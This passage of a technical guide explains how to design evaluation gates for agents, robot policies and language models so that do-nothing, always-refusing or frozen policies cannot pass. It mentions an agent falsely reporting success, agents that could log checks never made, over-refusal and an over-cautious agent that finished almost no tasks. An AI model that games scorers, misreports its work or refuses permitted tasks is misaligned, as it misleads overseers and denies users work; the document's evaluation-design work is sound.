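Neither page states that an empty agent now fails the hold cases. Fixing an answer key doesn't guarantee that it will, because an unchanged database may still be the correct answer. τ²-bench, the intermediate version that Sierra introduced in June 2025, still gave an empty run full marks on 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks examined in the *Veritas* study. A team that uses any version should run an empty agent on it and report its score beside the others.

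### Evidence that a refusal was deliberate

To separate a considered refusal from silence, the scorer needs more than the final database. For the customer with the non-refundable ticket, it could require four things:

1. The booking is unchanged.
2. The agent looked up the booking, and consulted the rule on changes if its instructions didn't already contain it.
3. The agent told the customer that it couldn't make the change, and gave the correct reason.
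4. The agent offered any alternative that the rules require, such as cancelling the flight and booking another.

The empty agent meets only the first requirement. An agent that refuses every request without checking fails the second. An agent that looks up each booking and then always refuses for the same reason may meet all four requirements here, but it will fail the paired case in which the ticket allows changes.

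The fourth requirement can turn a hold case into a mixed one. If the customer accepts the alternative, the right final database is no longer the original. The team should then label each action separately, marking the flight change as forbidden and the cancellation and new booking as required.

These duties often come from the company's rules and don't appear in the task's instructions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent giving a refund must ask for confirmation beforehand and report to the customer afterwards, even if the task mentions neither. Their *Veritas* software, which writes scoring programs automatically, therefore includes a library of such rules, with 77 for airlines and 698 for banking among them. The model that writes the scorer is told to search the library and include only the rules that apply.

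Their scoring programs use the database for every question it can settle, and the conversation only for the rest. But the database barely helps in a hold case, so the scorer has to rely on the log and the conversation. The software that runs the tools should write the log, so that the agent can't record a check it never made.

A team can also require the agent to record its refusal, perhaps by filing a code such as "fare does not allow changes" under the customer's request. An empty agent leaves the field blank, so comparing databases is enough to reject it. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses a related design. What the agent must write to the database depends on its reasoning, and the scorer checks both the database and the agent's message. In one case, an agent chose the right email account and tool but entered the word "False" as text where the system needed a true-or-false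 value. The agent then reported success, and only a check on the stored value's type revealed the error.

Strict evidence rules can also reject good refusals. An agent may find the fare type through a different tool from the one the scorer checks for, or explain the rule in unexpected words. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written scoring programs erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. They advise making each check as loose as possible while still separating correct solutions from wrong ones. Here, the scorer could accept any tool call that returned the fare type and any wording that gave the correct reason.

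The software tries each new scorer on a result known to be wrong, such as the task's starting state before any work, and rewrites the scorer once if it accepts that result. This safeguard needs care with hold cases, because the starting database is already correct. The trial should therefore combine that database with an empty conversation, which the scorer ought to reject.

### Robots that start without an instruction

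*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested hold cases on robot arms. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The study ran six trained policies in a simulated kitchen where the arm could perform any of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. It used 200 starting arrangements of the objects and changed only the instruction. Some instructions named a possible task. Others were blank, said "do something" or "xxx", or asked for something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese".

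An episode counted as a non-start only if the arm touched nothing, completed nothing and stayed within 5 cm of its initial position. With a blank instruction, none of the six policies had a non-start in 200 episodes. Five of them still completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of episodes, but it moved in every episode and touched the stove first in 198 of the 200.

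Each policy tended to fall back on one or two tasks. The policy π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate, whether the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx". When told to perform impossible actions, two versions of Nvidia's GR00T policy moved in every episode. One version completed some other task in 61% of episodes, and the other did so in 73%.

The usual success rate would have hidden this behaviour because it counts only the task designated for each starting arrangement. Given a blank instruction, one version of GR00T completed some task in 63% of episodes but the designated task in only 6.5%, so the success rate alone could suggest that the arm mostly stayed still. A hold case therefore has to check for every action the policy shouldn't take, not just the one the test designer had in mind.

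Jang and colleagues trace the fault to the training data, in which every instruction comes with a demonstrated movement. Some teams also delete the stationary steps, so the training data contains no examples of holding still. This was one of the remedies described earlier for robots that freeze, but it may make a robot more likely to move when it should hold still. A team that uses it should check the hold cases again.

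### Do the remedies block valid starts?

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. The second was a check at the start of each episode, which the paper calls a gate. It compares the movements the policy plans when given the instruction with those it plans when given a blank one. If the difference is no larger than the policy's normal random variation, the arm stays still for the whole episode. For the third, they retrained GR00T three times with different random seeds, replacing 15% of the instructions with blank, vague or random text paired with the action of holding still.

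The table shows some of the results. The hold rate is the lowest non-start rate across all types of blank, vague or meaningless instruction. The act rate is the success rate on valid instructions, with the rate before the remedy in brackets. For the retrained versions, the bracketed rate comes from a version trained the same way but without the replaced instructions.

| Remedy | Policy | Hold rate | Act rate | *A* + *B* − 1 |
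|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | π0.5 | 0% | 96.0% (96.0%) | −0.04 |
| Added sentence | SmolVLA | 0% | 1.0% (75.5%) | −0.99 |
| Start check | GR00T, Nvidia's version | 99.0% | 97.0% (96.0%) | 0.96 |
| Start check | SmolVLA | 100% | 67.5% (75.5%) | 0.68 |
| Start check | π0.5 | 66.0% | 73.5% (96.0%) | 0.40 |
| Retraining | GR00T, seed 0 | 87.5% | 95.0% (92.5%) | 0.83 |
| Retraining | GR00T, seed 1 | 1.0% | 91.5% (92.5%) | −0.08 |
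| Retraining | GR00T, seed 2 | 25.0% | 94.0% (92.5%) | 0.19 |

The added sentence never stopped a policy from starting. It severely reduced SmolVLA's performance on valid instructions and made three other policies perform unrequested tasks more often. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policies treated the sentence as part of the task description, not as a condition for starting.

The start check wrongly blocked between 0% and 5% of valid instructions on five of the six policies. On π0.5 it blocked 22%, mostly in three tasks, including the one the policy performs by default. When an instruction asks for the task the policy would have performed anyway, the planned movements hardly differ from those for a blank instruction, so the check predictably treats the instruction as empty. An average over all ten tasks would partly hide these errors, so a gate should also set a minimum score for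 each task.

A gate that required at least 90% on both rates would accept the start check on three of the six policies and reject every version of the other two remedies. If the gate measured only the hold rate, the start check would score perfectly on SmolVLA and on another policy, Evo-1, but an arm with its power switched off would get the same score.

Retraining barely affected valid starts, but its benefit depended on the random seed and on the definition of holding still. The retrained policies completed no tasks on blank, "do something" or "xxx" instructions and touched nothing in at least 98% of those episodes. However, small movements added up over the 300 steps. With seed 1, the arm typically drifted between 4.8 and 8.1 cm, depending on the instruction, so many episodes exceeded the 5 cm limit. This version would have scored far better with a 10 cm limit, but whether 8 cm of drift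 matters depends on what is near the arm.

The retrained versions learned to recognise meaningless instructions, but none learned to recognise an impossible task. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, they started every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. Tests that used only blank and random text would have missed this, so hold cases should also include requests that sound normal but can't be carried out.

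A simpler safeguard blocks all movement unless an instruction is present. It would prevent every unrequested task under a blank instruction, but it would not have prevented the 180 unrequested tasks that π0.5 completed in 200 episodes when told to "do something". Testers also need to check what text reaches the policy. The software that ran one version of GR00T replaces a blank instruction by default with "Perform the task", so a test in which the robot should hold still instead tells it to act.

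All these results come from one simulated kitchen with no dangerous tasks, so they don't show how often such starts would happen or cause harm in a real workplace.

### Waiting for people to pass

A robot moving among people has to hold for a few seconds at a time and then carry on. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, measure this with a yielding score. They define a zone in front of the robot, 1.5 metres deep and 90 degrees wide. The score is

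time steps with a person in the zone and speed at most 0.1 m/s / time steps with a person in the zone.

Unlike the stop fraction, this score counts only stops that have an apparent reason. A do-nothing robot still gets 100% if anyone enters its zone, and an undefined result if nobody does. The researchers warn that a robot which freezes near people gains credit without making progress. Their own method, CALF, is a network that learns to navigate from laser scans of people's legs. They compared it with several others in simulated corridors and rooms:

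| Method | Reached goal | Timed out | Collided at fault | Yielding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | 77.7% | 20.1% | 0.9% | 64.5% |
| TAGD | 88.2% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 63.0% |
| CALF | 95.1% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 32.4% |
| CALF, trained with people as discs | 73.1% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |

The dynamic window approach, a standard method that repeatedly picks the best of several possible speeds and directions, had the highest yielding score. It also ran out of time in a fifth of episodes, so Vaglio and colleagues attribute part of its score to freezing. CALF yielded half as often but almost always finished, which suggests that it set off again after stopping. A floor of 50% on the yielding score would reject CALF and accept the dynamic window approach, even though the latter often got stuck. But some yielding seems to matter, since the version of CALF that almost never yielded had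 far more collisions.

TAGD, an earlier learned method, shows that a policy can score high on yielding without timing out often. It was slower than CALF, though, averaging 17.9 seconds to reach the goal compared with CALF's 13.7.

A low score can also reflect good navigation. When Vaglio and colleagues tried CALF on a real robot, the robot usually steered round people early and stopped only when they blocked every way past. The robot could safely pass some of the people in the zone, but the score counts passing them as a failure to yield. A stricter test would label an encounter as a hold case only if the robot has no safe way round.

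Scoring by time step also lets a robot that stops in front of a group of people standing still collect credit for the rest of the episode. If each encounter counts once instead, one long freeze is worth no more than one short wait. The team could report two rates: the share of encounters in which the robot stopped in time, and the share in which it moved off within, say, three seconds of the way becoming clear. When the people don't move, the robot would have to find another route within a set time. A do-nothing robot would score 100% on stopping and 0% on moving off.

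The training reward raises the same issue. CALF's robot gained up to 0.1 points per step for waiting with someone in the zone and lost 0.02 on every step. If it stood 0.75 metres from a person, it would gain 0.05 and lose 0.02, a net gain of 0.03 per step. Over a full episode of 500 steps this comes to 15 points, more than the 9-point penalty for running out of time. The robot doesn't appear to have learned to wait for points, since the reward for reaching the goal was larger still and CALF rarely timed out, but a policy that had difficulty reaching the goal might learn to do so.

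### Refusals in language models

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so it passes a gate that only limits harmful answers, just as a do-nothing policy passes one that only limits collisions. The gate therefore also needs act cases. Here, the hold cases are harmful requests and the act cases are benign ones. Refusing a benign request is called over-refusal.

The most informative benign requests resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts use an alarming word in a harmless sense, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. A model that reacts to the word alone will refuse both kinds. Jang and colleagues' retrained robots had a similar fault, since they responded to the form of an instruction and not to whether it made sense in that kitchen.

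A second ceiling, on refusals of benign requests, rejects the model that always refuses, but it can leave a gap. Suppose the software detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The gate allows harmful answers to at most 5% of harmful requests and refusals of at most 10% of benign ones. These figures are illustrative:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused, by phrase | Benign requests answered usefully | Two ceilings |
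|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | pass |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 0% | fail |
| Always complies | 96% | 0% | 95% | fail |
| Selective | 2% | 4% | 93% | pass |

The empty answer contains no harmful content and no refusal phrase, so it meets both ceilings. The gate also needs a floor on useful answers to benign requests, and the team has to check the content of those answers. Checking content would also catch a model that avoids the listed phrases but changes the subject or gives advice too vague to use.

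Tests rarely contain harmful and benign prompts in the same proportions as real use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that refuses 4% of benign requests will refuse about 40 of them for every harmful request it receives. A single harmful answer may do much more damage than one of those refusals, so the team has to consider both how often each error would occur and how much damage it would do when setting limits on harmful answers and benign refusals.

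Agents can become over-cautious too. In the OS-Harm tests, one agent given general safety instructions finished almost none of the tasks whose risks came later. A team that adds a safety instruction or filter should therefore repeat both the act cases and the hold cases, as Jang and colleagues did with their robots.

### Unanswered questions

A model that answers no questions makes no factual errors, so testers should report the error rate together with coverage, the share of questions that the model tried to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses results from the GPT-5 system card to compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row can be calculated from the others.

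| Result | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini gave almost the same share of correct answers, but GPT-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors because it declined half the questions. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. If a gate allowed errors on at most 30% of all questions, only GPT-5-thinking-mini of the two would pass, but so would a model that never answered.

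A penalty for wrong answers doesn't remove that problem, because declining can still score best, as waiting did for the clumsy robot arm. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04 and o4-mini averages −0.51, while a model that declines everything scores 0. A gate that uses such a score therefore needs a minimum for coverage or correct answers.

To compare models fairly, testers can measure errors at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. They ask the model for an answer and a confidence rating on every question, sort the questions from most to least confident, and calculate the error rate for the top 10%, 20% and so on. Suppose a model makes 3 errors in its 100 most confident answers, 40 in the top 500 and 300 in all 1,000. Its error rate is 3% at 10% coverage, 8% at 50% and 30% at 100%. A gate could require an error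 rate of at most 10% at 50% coverage. If the same model's confidence ratings were meaningless, its error rate would be about 30% at every level, and it would fail.

A factual question can be an act case for one model and a hold case for another, depending on what each knows, so a curve of errors against coverage suits such questions better than fixed labels. Fixed labels work when nobody could answer from the material provided. For instance, testers can ask when a contract expires, once with the full contract and once with the date removed. The model should give the date in the first case and say it is missing in the second. Neither a model that always declines nor one that always gives a date can pass both cases.

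## Setting thresholds and the number of episodes, with a complete example

Engineers can base a threshold on what the task requires, on how much the scores of known-good policies vary, or on the scores of the last accepted version. They then need to run enough episodes to distinguish a policy that meets the threshold from one that passed by luck.

### What the task requires

Suppose a robot arm handles 1,000 parts a day. A worker can place up to 200 parts by hand when the arm fails, so the arm's success rate must be at least 0.80. The worker also has time to restart a frozen arm 20 times a day, so the arm may freeze in at most 2% of episodes. The gripper must travel at least 1.5 metres per part at no more than 0.1 m/s, so every placement takes at least 15 seconds of movement. All the robot-arm figures in this section are illustrative.

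These thresholds don't depend on any policy's scores, so they stay the same when someone retrains the policy. They change only when the job changes. For example, if the factory raised the speed limit to 0.2 m/s, a placement could take as little as 7.5 seconds, and the 15-second floor might reject a good, fast policy.

Some teams build the gate before deciding what the task requires. Grynets and colleagues planned to screen models for an office-automation agent with a 5% ceiling on calls to tools that don't exist and a 60% floor on completed tasks. They call both numbers placeholders and say screening can't start until the team agrees on them.

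### How much known-good policies vary

A limit such as 0.20 unwanted contacts per episode is harder to derive from the task. Engineers can instead run several policies they trust and several they have rejected. If the trusted ones average between 0.08 and 0.15 contacts and the rejected ones at least 0.45, any ceiling between 0.15 and 0.45 separates the two groups.

A ceiling just above 0.15 would still be a poor choice, because contact counts vary by chance. A policy that averages 0.15 contacts per episode makes about 30 in 200 episodes. If contacts occur independently, it will exceed a ceiling of 0.16 (32 contacts) in about 31% of tests and a ceiling of 0.20 (40 contacts) in about 3%.

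The engineers also have to confirm that the trusted policies did the task in the episodes they use. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) scored six policies that pushed a bowl across a table. One rule required the robot's hand to stay above a set height whenever it touched something, and a higher score meant a wider margin of safety. Runs in which the hand never touched anything scored about 80, while runs with contact scored around 0. One policy missed the bowl nine times. If engineers set a floor from the average of all these runs, a policy could meet it by missing the bowl.

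Grynets and colleagues use the spread of results to decide whether a change to a system has had any effect. They run the old and new versions at least five times each and count a difference only if it is larger than

range of the old version's scores + range of the new version's scores + a fixed tolerance.

Suppose the arm's idle-motion ratio ranges from 0.05 to 0.07 with the old version and from 0.06 to 0.09 with the new one, and the tolerance is 0.01. The averages would have to differ by more than 0.06, so this comparison gives no result. The rule is simple and cautious, but extra testing can make a real difference harder to establish, because a range can only widen as engineers add runs.

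Results from a known-good policy also go out of date. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it succeeded in none of eight runs from the same arrangements. The team should therefore rerun a known-good policy alongside each candidate.

### Comparing with the last accepted version

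NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator, a tool for testing language models, includes a gate of this kind. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* explains that a team lists its benchmarks in a file and sets the largest drop it will accept on each. In the example file, the score may fall by at most 1 percentage point on a critical benchmark and 1.5 points on a supporting one. Advisory benchmarks appear in the report but can't block a release.

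A drop of 1 point matters more when the score is already low, because it is a relative loss of 10% for a model that scored 10% but only about 1% for one that scored 80%. The team can therefore also limit the relative drop, but only when the old score is below a chosen level, such as 20%.

The gate matches the two models' results question by question and gives each benchmark one of four results:

| Result | Cause | Effect on a critical or supporting benchmark |
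|---|---|---|
| Pass | The drop is within the limit | Release can proceed if all the others pass |
| Breach | The drop exceeds the limit | Release blocked |
| Missing | A listed benchmark has no results | Release blocked |
| Insufficient evidence | Fewer than 10 matched results, or no record of individual answers | Inconclusive, unless another benchmark blocks the release |

The "missing" result stops a team from passing by leaving out a test. For the robot arm, the outcome rate should be on the required list, so that a broken tray scale can't leave the gate checking only its three ceilings. The software also returns different exit codes for an inconclusive verdict and a pass.

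Matching helps because both versions face the same easy and hard cases. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds in these cases. Suppose a new robot policy fails 12 episodes that the old one completed, and completes 4 that the old one failed. Its success rate over 200 episodes is 4 points lower, and chance would produce a split at least this bad only 3.8% of the time. If the split were 32 to 24, the drop would also be 4 points, but chance would produce a split at least that bad 17% of the time.

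NVIDIA separates the question of whether a drop is real from the question of whether it is too large, which is the one its gate tests. According to the gate's documentation, a benchmark passes when the measured drop is within the limit. The software also calculates a 95% confidence interval for the drop, but the documented pass rule doesn't use it. With few episodes, such a rule can fail a good policy or pass a bad one. If two equally good robot policies have different outcomes on 20 of 200 episodes, the new one will breach a 1-point limit about 25% of the time. A policy can also pass on just ten matched episodes with no new failures, although one that newly failed a quarter of all episodes would produce that result about 6% of the time.

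*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It looks for the least communication a team of robots needs to do its job, and compares each option with a reference in which the robots share everything. An option passes only if the lower confidence bound on the difference in success is at least −0.05. A small test gives a wide confidence interval, which makes it harder to pass.

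Every limit in NVIDIA's examples caps the drop from the old model's score, and none sets a fixed minimum score. If a team had accepted a do-nothing policy, the next do-nothing candidate would show no drop and pass.

### Small declines that add up

A policy can also become poor gradually. NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* describes an automatic check that compares each proposed code change with a rerun of the baseline from the branch it will join, which already includes all earlier changes. For a standard check, NVIDIA suggests allowing a drop of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If a robot policy started with a success rate of 86% and each new version was 4 points worse than the last, every version would pass, and the tenth new version would succeed only 46% of the time.

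With a limit of 1 point, the decline is slower, but twelve releases could still lower the rate from 86% to 74%. A fixed floor of 80% would stop this decline by the seventh release, regardless of the previous version's score.

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. Each simulated update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

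When Feng and colleagues compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended significantly worse than they started. When they required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, the decline stopped.

Comparing only with the original version has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a decline from later gains. In another simulation, the updates improved for fifteen rounds and then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The approval rule that compared each update with the original approved almost everything, because even the worse updates met that standard. It performed worst overall, and the rule that compared each update with the last approved version performed best. A fixed floor for the robot arm would have the same weakness, since a policy could fall from 95% to 86% and still pass a floor of 80%.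 The team should therefore combine the floor with a comparison against the best version it has accepted.

US medical-device rules already use a fixed reference in one situation. According to FDA slides, a manufacturer may change some devices under a plan approved in advance. A new device that has to show it is equivalent to one of these must be compared with the version cleared before the changes.

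### A lower bound instead of an average

The gate should require the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate to reach 0.80, because a rate measured in 200 episodes can differ from the policy's true rate by several points. For *k* successes in *n* episodes, this bound is the rate *L* at which a policy would achieve *k* or more successes exactly 5% of the time. With 200 episodes, a policy whose true rate is 0.78 would pass this gate less than 1% of the time, compared with about 28% if the gate required only a measured rate of 0.80.

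This method is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, and Python's SciPy library can calculate it:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def lower_bound(k, n):
    if k == 0:
        return 0.0
    return beta.ppf(0.05, k, n - k + 1)

lower_bound(172, 200)    # about 0.813
lower_bound(164, 200)    # about 0.769
```

A policy with 164 successes has an average of 0.82, but it fails because its true rate could easily be below 0.80.

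*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing reinforcement-learning policies in noisy conditions, applies the same rule to failures. It certifies a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the required limit. The paper separates two choices a team has to make: how much risk to tolerate, which sets the limit, and how sure to be that the policy is within that limit, which sets the confidence level.

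### Choosing the number of episodes

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals for tests of ten trials. Eight successes are consistent with a true rate from 49% to 94%, and even ten successes give a lower limit of only 72%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials. These intervals are two-sided, so their lower limits are slightly lower than the one-sided bound used here would be.

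The next table gives the number of successes a policy needs for its one-sided bound to reach 0.80. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true rate of 86% gets at least that many.

| Episodes | Successes needed | As a percentage | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 86% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 5% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 28% |
| 100 | 87 | 87% | 46% |
| 200 | 170 | 85% | 70% |
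| 1,000 | 822 | 82.2% | over 99.9% |

In every row, a policy with a true success rate of exactly 80% has at most a 5% chance of passing, so adding episodes doesn't loosen the requirement. The extra episodes mainly make a good policy less likely to fail, but they take time to run, and 1,000 one-minute episodes take nearly 17 hours. If the team expects candidates to succeed about 90% of the time, 200 episodes are enough, because such a policy passes the gate about 99% of the time.

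Comparing two policies takes more episodes than checking one against a floor. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 requires about 356 trials per policy, at a 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, and estimated an 11% probability that the second was really better.

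A graded score can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, reports that researchers in one case needed 80 trials to establish a difference in success, but only 18 with a continuous measure of progress. Measuring progress is useful for comparing versions, but it can't replace a minimum success rate. For example, another of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the task in only four.

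These calculations assume that episodes are independent. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so repeating an arrangement added much less information than trying a new one would have. If the robot arm's 200 episodes use only ten starting positions, the bound may be far too tight. The team should vary the positions as widely as they vary in the factory.

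The team also has to fix the number of episodes in advance. If engineers recalculate the bound after every episode and stop as soon as it reaches 0.80, a weak policy has many chances to pass by luck. Some sequential tests are designed for early stopping, and *Physical AI* describes one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without increasing the error rate.

### Freezes that averages hide

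Suppose a policy freezes in 5% of episodes. The chance that a test of 20 episodes contains no freeze is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. With 200 episodes it is about 0.00004.

If a policy never freezes in *n* test episodes, the 95% upper bound on its freezing rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. For 200 episodes the bound is 1.5%, so a test with no freezes doesn't show that the policy never freezes. At a true rate of 1.5%, an arm handling 1,000 parts a day would freeze about 15 times a day.

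An average can hide frozen episodes, as noted earlier. Suppose the policy normally has a stop fraction of 0.12, but 5% of its episodes are fully frozen, with a stop fraction of 1. The average is

0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.164,

which passes a ceiling of 0.20. The policy could freeze in up to 9% of episodes before its average exceeded 0.20. Lowering the ceiling to 0.13 would catch most of these freezes, but it would also reject a policy that never froze and merely paused slightly longer in each episode.

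The gate should therefore count the episodes with a stop fraction above 0.5 and allow at most 2%, or four in 200. A policy that freezes in 5% of episodes has a 2.6% chance of meeting this limit. With 20 episodes, the limit allows no freezes, yet the same policy would pass 36% of the time.

This 2% is a limit on the observed share, so it is looser than the rule for success. Four freezes in 200 episodes give an upper bound of about 4.5% on the true rate. If the team needed 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2%, it could not allow a single freeze in 200 episodes. It would probably need a longer test, or good policies would often fail.

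NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* explains that the evaluation software averages a model's repeated attempts at a problem before analysing them. For example, two correct answers and one wrong one become 0.67. The page on comparing runs instead describes matching each attempt separately, and its default setting treats any score above 0 as correct. If the software applied that setting to averaged scores, a problem that the model failed in two attempts out of three would count as correct. A team should therefore test how its version of the software handles repeated attempts.

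### Many candidates on the same episodes

A 5% chance of error applies to one test of one policy. If a team tests 20 inadequate policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing the same episodes can raise this chance further, because engineers may start to fit the policy to those episodes as they learn from each result.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this with a language model that repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest types. It proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the software tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. A false promotion was an accepted change that brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. These are the totals for 30 runs:

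| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes | False promotions | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | about 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| McNemar's test at 5% | about 190 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| REUSE, their own method | about 95 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Using 10,000 test examples instead of 2,000 only reduced false promotions under the highest-score rule from 75 to 71. McNemar's test removed most of them, so a team that makes a few releases a year would gain a lot just from adopting it.

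REUSE shows the model only whether the software accepted a change, not the change's score. It also requires stronger evidence as the search continues. With an overall error limit of 5% and one candidate per round, the error allowance is 1.25% in the first round and, if nothing has been accepted, 0.42% in the second. The experiment covered a single classification task, so the same rates may not apply to robots or language-model agents.

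Engineers repairing a policy need to know more than whether it passed. They can diagnose faults on a separate set of development episodes and keep the gate's episodes for the final decision.

### The repaired robot gate

The repaired gate keeps the three ceilings that the do-nothing policy originally passed and adds three conditions:

- at least 15 seconds of task movement per episode, on average
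- a stop fraction above 0.5 in at most 2% of episodes
- a one-sided 95% lower bound on success of at least 0.80

An episode succeeds if the tray starts empty and the scale under it detects the part within 60 seconds. Task movement is any movement that belongs to a step of the task, including backing away to try again. All 200 episodes are act cases, so the team would test hold cases separately.

The table gives illustrative results for five policies. "Fail" marks each value that breaks a limit.

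| Metric | Limit | Working | Do-nothing | Repeats approach | Sometimes freezes | Knocks things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-motion ratio, by episode time | at most 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Unwanted contacts per episode | at most 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60, fail |
| Status messages per episode | at most 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Task movement per episode | at least 15 s | 33 s | 0 s, fail | 50 s | 31 s | 32 s |
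| Episodes with a stop fraction above 0.5 | at most 2% | 1% | 100%, fail | 0% | 5%, fail | 0.5% |
| Successes in 200 episodes | | 172 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 190 |
| Lower bound on success | at least 0.80 | 0.813 | 0, fail | 0, fail | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Verdict | | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The do-nothing policy still meets all three original ceilings but fails all three new conditions, any one of which would have been enough to reject it.

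The policy that repeats its approach moves towards the part, backs away without closing the gripper and tries again until time runs out. It has more task movement than any other policy and never stops for long, so only the lower bound on success rejects it.

The policy that sometimes freezes has a higher completion rate than the working one, and the lower bound on that rate is well above 0.80. It fails because it froze in 10 of its 200 episodes. Its average stop fraction is 0.164, as calculated earlier, so it would have passed a ceiling of 0.20 on the average. In the factory it would need about 50 restarts a day, but the worker only has time for 20.

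The policy with 190 successes has the best outcome rate but makes 120 unwanted contacts, three times the limit. A gate that measured only outcomes would have ranked it first. The engineers should check whether those contacts are spread across many episodes or concentrated in a few, because the average doesn't show which.

None of these verdicts depends on the activity floor. The floor is also fairly weak because it applies to an average. If the working policy froze in half its episodes, it would still average 16.5 seconds of task movement. Here the floor mainly helps engineers diagnose a failure.

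The working policy passes by only two successes. If its true rate is 86%, it would fail a repeat of the whole test about 30% of the time. If the engineers reran the test whenever a policy narrowly failed, a policy with a true rate of exactly 80% would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from about 4% to about 8%. They would do better to choose a larger test beforehand, or to improve the policy until it succeeds about 90% of the time.
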